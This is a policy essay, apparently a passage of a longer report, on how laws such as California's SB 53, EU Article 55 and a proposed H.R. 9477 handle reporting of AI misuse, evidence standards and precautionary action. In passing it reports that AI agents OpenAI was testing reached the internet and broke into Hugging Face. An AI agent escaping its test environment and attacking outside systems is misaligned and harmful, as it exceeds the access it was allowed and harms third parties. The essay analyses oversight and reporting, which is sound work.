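California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists the kinds of incident that count. The clearest case of misuse on the list is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Cyberattacks count only if they had no meaningful human oversight. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that the definition also leaves out the spread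 of disinformation.

The table below applies the wording of three of the texts to four cases, assuming each law covers the place where the case happened. No court has ruled on any of these points.

| Case | SB 53 | Article 55 | H.R. 9477, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The father's call from his "daughter" | No | No | No |
| The GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Probably not: humans approved key steps, and no known damage came near the threshold | Perhaps, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, as evidence of a dangerous hacking capability |
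| Terrorists kill 60 people with a chemical weapon that a chatbot helped them make | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same plot, but a suspicious chemical supplier stops it | Probably not, because nobody came to harm | Probably not | Yes, as a near miss |

H.R. 9477 treats near misses much as the AIID does, because it counts harm that only an outsider or luck prevented. By contrast, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) lists "misuse" among the terms for NIST and its partners to define, but its database would collect flaws in AI systems, whether or not anyone had exploited them. The database might record that a product lets customers clone any voice without consent but have no entry for the father's call.

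An accident has already tested SB 53's reporting threshold. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part. A state official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public first learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, which disclosed it in July, days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible, KQED reported.

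The state's emergency office replied that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A threshold is reasonable, since an agency that received reports of every minor intrusion would struggle to find the serious ones. But a threshold that excludes a break-in by hundreds of AI agents will also exclude nearly all the misuse in the two large databases. OpenAI had opposed the law but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

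### The company still writes the report

A legal duty to report misuse changes which cases companies disclose. Suppose an AI company learns of 200 cases in a year, of which 100 make it look vigilant and 100 make it look careless. If reporting is voluntary, it might publish 90 of the first kind and 10 of the second, so a tenth of the published cases are unflattering. If a legal duty raised the second number to 80, nearly half of the published cases would be unflattering.

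A company required to report misuse would still describe its own cases. If its model had helped a fraudster for four months, it might be true both that its investigators had "disrupted a sophisticated operation" and that the company had ignored six complaints from victims. The company would choose to report the first.

California's form does little to prevent this. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the law requires only "a short and plain statement" of what happened, the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The Code of Practice and H.R. 9477 are better because they also call for information about causes and failed safeguards. A company can still answer selectively, but only by omitting or misstating a particular fact, and an inspector can check for that.

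A company that must report incidents only once it learns of them has a reason not to look for them. Drug manufacturers have the same incentive, but doctors and patients can report directly to the FDA. Members of the public can also report to California's Office of Emergency Services, though a fraud victim who doesn't know which model the criminals used can give it little information.

Outside investigators can correct a company's framing only if they choose their own questions. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days of activity from 26 June, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Their findings may well be accurate, but they couldn't establish whether OpenAI had been careless.

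H.R. 9477 would let the Secretary of Commerce demand records, question people under oath and impose penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. The Secretary could use these powers to order a confidential inspection of logs, which a company can now refuse. The audits in Illinois are much narrower. As METR explains, the auditor will check whether a developer followed the required procedures, which doesn't establish whether its models are safe or its account of an attack is true.

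### Who should submit reports, and who should investigate

Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They found that some systems help an industry learn and others hold companies accountable, but few do both. A pilot who expects a fine is unlikely to report a mistake voluntarily. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems for the two goals and asking many groups for reports. The American aviation regulator, for instance, has at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of employee.

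Dixon and Frase, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put more weight on consistency. They found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. They therefore propose one national framework with a shared minimum set of questions.

| | Wei and Heim | Dixon and Frase |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits | Companies, employees, users and victims, often through separate systems | Companies by law; professionals voluntarily; the public and journalists as citizens |
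| Who receives | A regulator for accountability, perhaps a different body for learning | Government agencies or other independent organisations with common rules |
| Who investigates | Depends on the system's goal | An independent agency that looks for root causes and recommends changes |
| Main weakness | Information about one incident may be spread across several systems | One framework may deter people who fear punishment |

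The designs are compatible, and misuse probably needs parts of both. If a gang uses a chatbot to break into a bank, the bank knows about the damage and the AI company knows about the prompts, so both need somewhere to report. Asking both the same questions would let an investigator match their reports. The investigator should be able to demand logs but not issue fines, so that honest reporting is less risky. A separate regulator should punish companies that conceal misuse.

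McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, where they meet less political resistance. That is probably the quickest way to get a working system. It would initially cover the break-in at the bank but not calls like the father's.

### Matching the action to the evidence

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which responding early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. It favours laws that generate more evidence. So does the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A co-author of the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, which has an interest in rules under which governments trust companies first.

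Governments have to respond to reports while they wait for better evidence. They can limit the damage from a mistake by requiring stronger evidence for actions that are harder to undo.

| Evidence | Example | Suitable action | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A percentage or trend without identifiable events | AI drives 80% of ransomware | Ask for the list of cases | No warning or rule |
| One credible report of a specific event | An AI company says a gang used its model to enter a bank | Warn likely targets and name the source; tell the company to preserve its logs; request data | Follow up within 30 days |
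| Partial corroboration | The bank confirms the break-in but can't tell whether AI was involved | A temporary, reversible measure aimed at the confirmed part, such as extra login checks at banks | Ends after 90 days unless new evidence arrives |
| A verified pattern | Courts, banks and two AI companies confirm a dozen similar break-ins from their own records | A lasting rule, such as a duty on AI companies to check who uses hacking tools | Regular review |

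The 30-day and 90-day periods are suggestions, but each action needs an end date. Without one, a measure based on weak evidence can stay in force simply because nobody gets round to removing it.

To count as verified, a pattern should still hold after an analyst leaves out each class of reporter in turn. It doesn't have to be growing, because a large, steady harm can justify a rule. But if supporters of a rule argue that misuse is increasing, they need to show an increase. The evidence that Mengesha and colleagues collected isn't enough to show one for AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms.

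Some measures need less evidence because they work whether or not AI was used. If banks called customers back before sending large emergency payments, they would protect the father from both a cloned voice and a human mimic. A ban on voice-cloning software would help only if software had produced the voice. A government that is unsure of AI's part in a crime should therefore look first for measures that work either way.

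### A severe threat with one witness

Suppose an AI company tells a government that a group has used its model to plan the release of a dangerous virus. Only the company has the logs. It believes the group has ordered DNA from a commercial supplier, but doesn't know which one. Officials could ask all suppliers to hold certain orders for two weeks while they investigate, but by the table above, one report justifies only a warning and a request for data.

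The precautionary case for going further is that expected harm depends on severity as well as probability. A measure is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *r* is the share of the harm that the measure would prevent, *H* is the harm and *C* is the cost of the measure. Suppose the attack would do $10 billion of damage, and holding the orders would cost $20 million and prevent half of the damage on average. The hold is then worthwhile if *p* is above 0.4%. If officials had put the probability of such a plot at 1%, and the company's report has a likelihood ratio of 2, the probability is now about 2%. They should order the hold, even though the report is probably wrong.

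Waiting for certainty also has a poor record. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California called the dangers that SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, was meant to address "hypothetical", and the governor vetoed the bill. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety bill, told Mission Local that governments should prepare for such attacks as they do for other threats to national security. The break-in shows that the critics underestimated the danger, but it doesn't show that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes the bill would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress at the time, with financial support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

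One argument against acting on interested claims is that the party reporting the threat can influence the formula's inputs. Suppose the true probability is 0.1%. The hold isn't worth its cost for a $10 billion catastrophe, where the threshold is 0.4%. But if the company describes a $100 billion catastrophe instead, the threshold falls to 0.04%, and the hold seems worthwhile without any new evidence. Officials have no reliable way to tell a 2% threat from a 0.1% threat, so a company that can describe a large enough disaster could justify almost any measure. Acting on every alarm also encourages more of them, and suppliers may start to ignore alarms after holding orders for several false ones.

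Acting on an unverified report often harms people who had no say in the decision. A security firm's AI-assisted report allegedly led to MeetingTV's domains being blocked. All of Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government's order in June 2026. The government lifted the order within weeks, but even a temporary order may do permanent damage, because a small company that loses an essential tool for a month may not recover.

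The precautionary case is stronger for the two-week hold, which imposes little burden and gives officials time to check the claim. An official should read the logs that weekend, and the suppliers should search their orders. If the suppliers find nothing by Monday and the logs are unconvincing, officials should end the hold early. If one supplier finds a matching order, the government has partial corroboration from a party with its own records, and the police can search the address.

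A lasting rule is harder to justify. If a permanent licensing system for laboratories would cost $3 billion and this plot were the only argument for it, the probability would have to exceed 60%. Other threats might justify such a system, but its supporters would need evidence of them. A severe threat can therefore justify a temporary measure before anyone has corroborated the report, but one company's report still doesn't establish a pattern.

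### Side effects of strict standards

The most obvious drawback of stricter rules on reporting and evidence is liability. A candid report to a regulator could help someone sue the company, so its lawyers will want the report to contain as little as possible. H.R. 9477 would keep reports out of court cases against the company that filed them. Victims should lose little, because they could still sue using other evidence, such as chat logs, which exist whether or not a company files a report.

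Another clause in the bill is harder to defend. It would bar federal, state and local governments from using the information in a report to regulate the company that submitted it, except to respond to a risk or enforce the reporting duty. If fifty honest reports from a company revealed a pattern of misuse, officials might have to prove the pattern again from other sources before imposing a lasting rule on it. The clause would encourage candour but defeat much of its purpose.

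Confidentiality creates a similar problem. California exempts the reports from its public records law, with good reason, because they may contain trade secrets or details useful to attackers. The public will get an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. An editor won't be able to tell whether the incidents in it are already in a database, or whether anyone besides the company confirmed them. The state could publish the month, type of harm and kind of corroboration for each incident without naming anyone, although with so few developers covered, readers might guess which one was involved.

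Companies may also publish less. A company that describes an attack in public invites questions from regulators and plaintiffs that a silent rival avoids. If it reports confidentially, it can justify its silence by saying it has already told the authorities. There is little sign of this so far, and Anthropic and OpenAI both made major disclosures in the months after SB 53 took effect. But the law covered hardly any of those cases, so they don't show how companies would behave under a broad duty to report.

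A regulator can reduce the risk by punishing concealment much more heavily than honest mistakes. H.R. 9477 would let companies file an incomplete report first and add to it later. But the difference in penalties must not be so large that companies report everything, because staff who receive thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one.

Strict evidence standards also favour reporters with money. A security vendor can attach file fingerprints and a technical analysis, while the father has only his phone and his memory of the call. If a regulator or database operator demands the same proof from both, it will hear mostly from vendors. It should ask each for the evidence they could reasonably have. For the father, that would be the call record, a note of what the voice said and his daughter's statement that she never rang.
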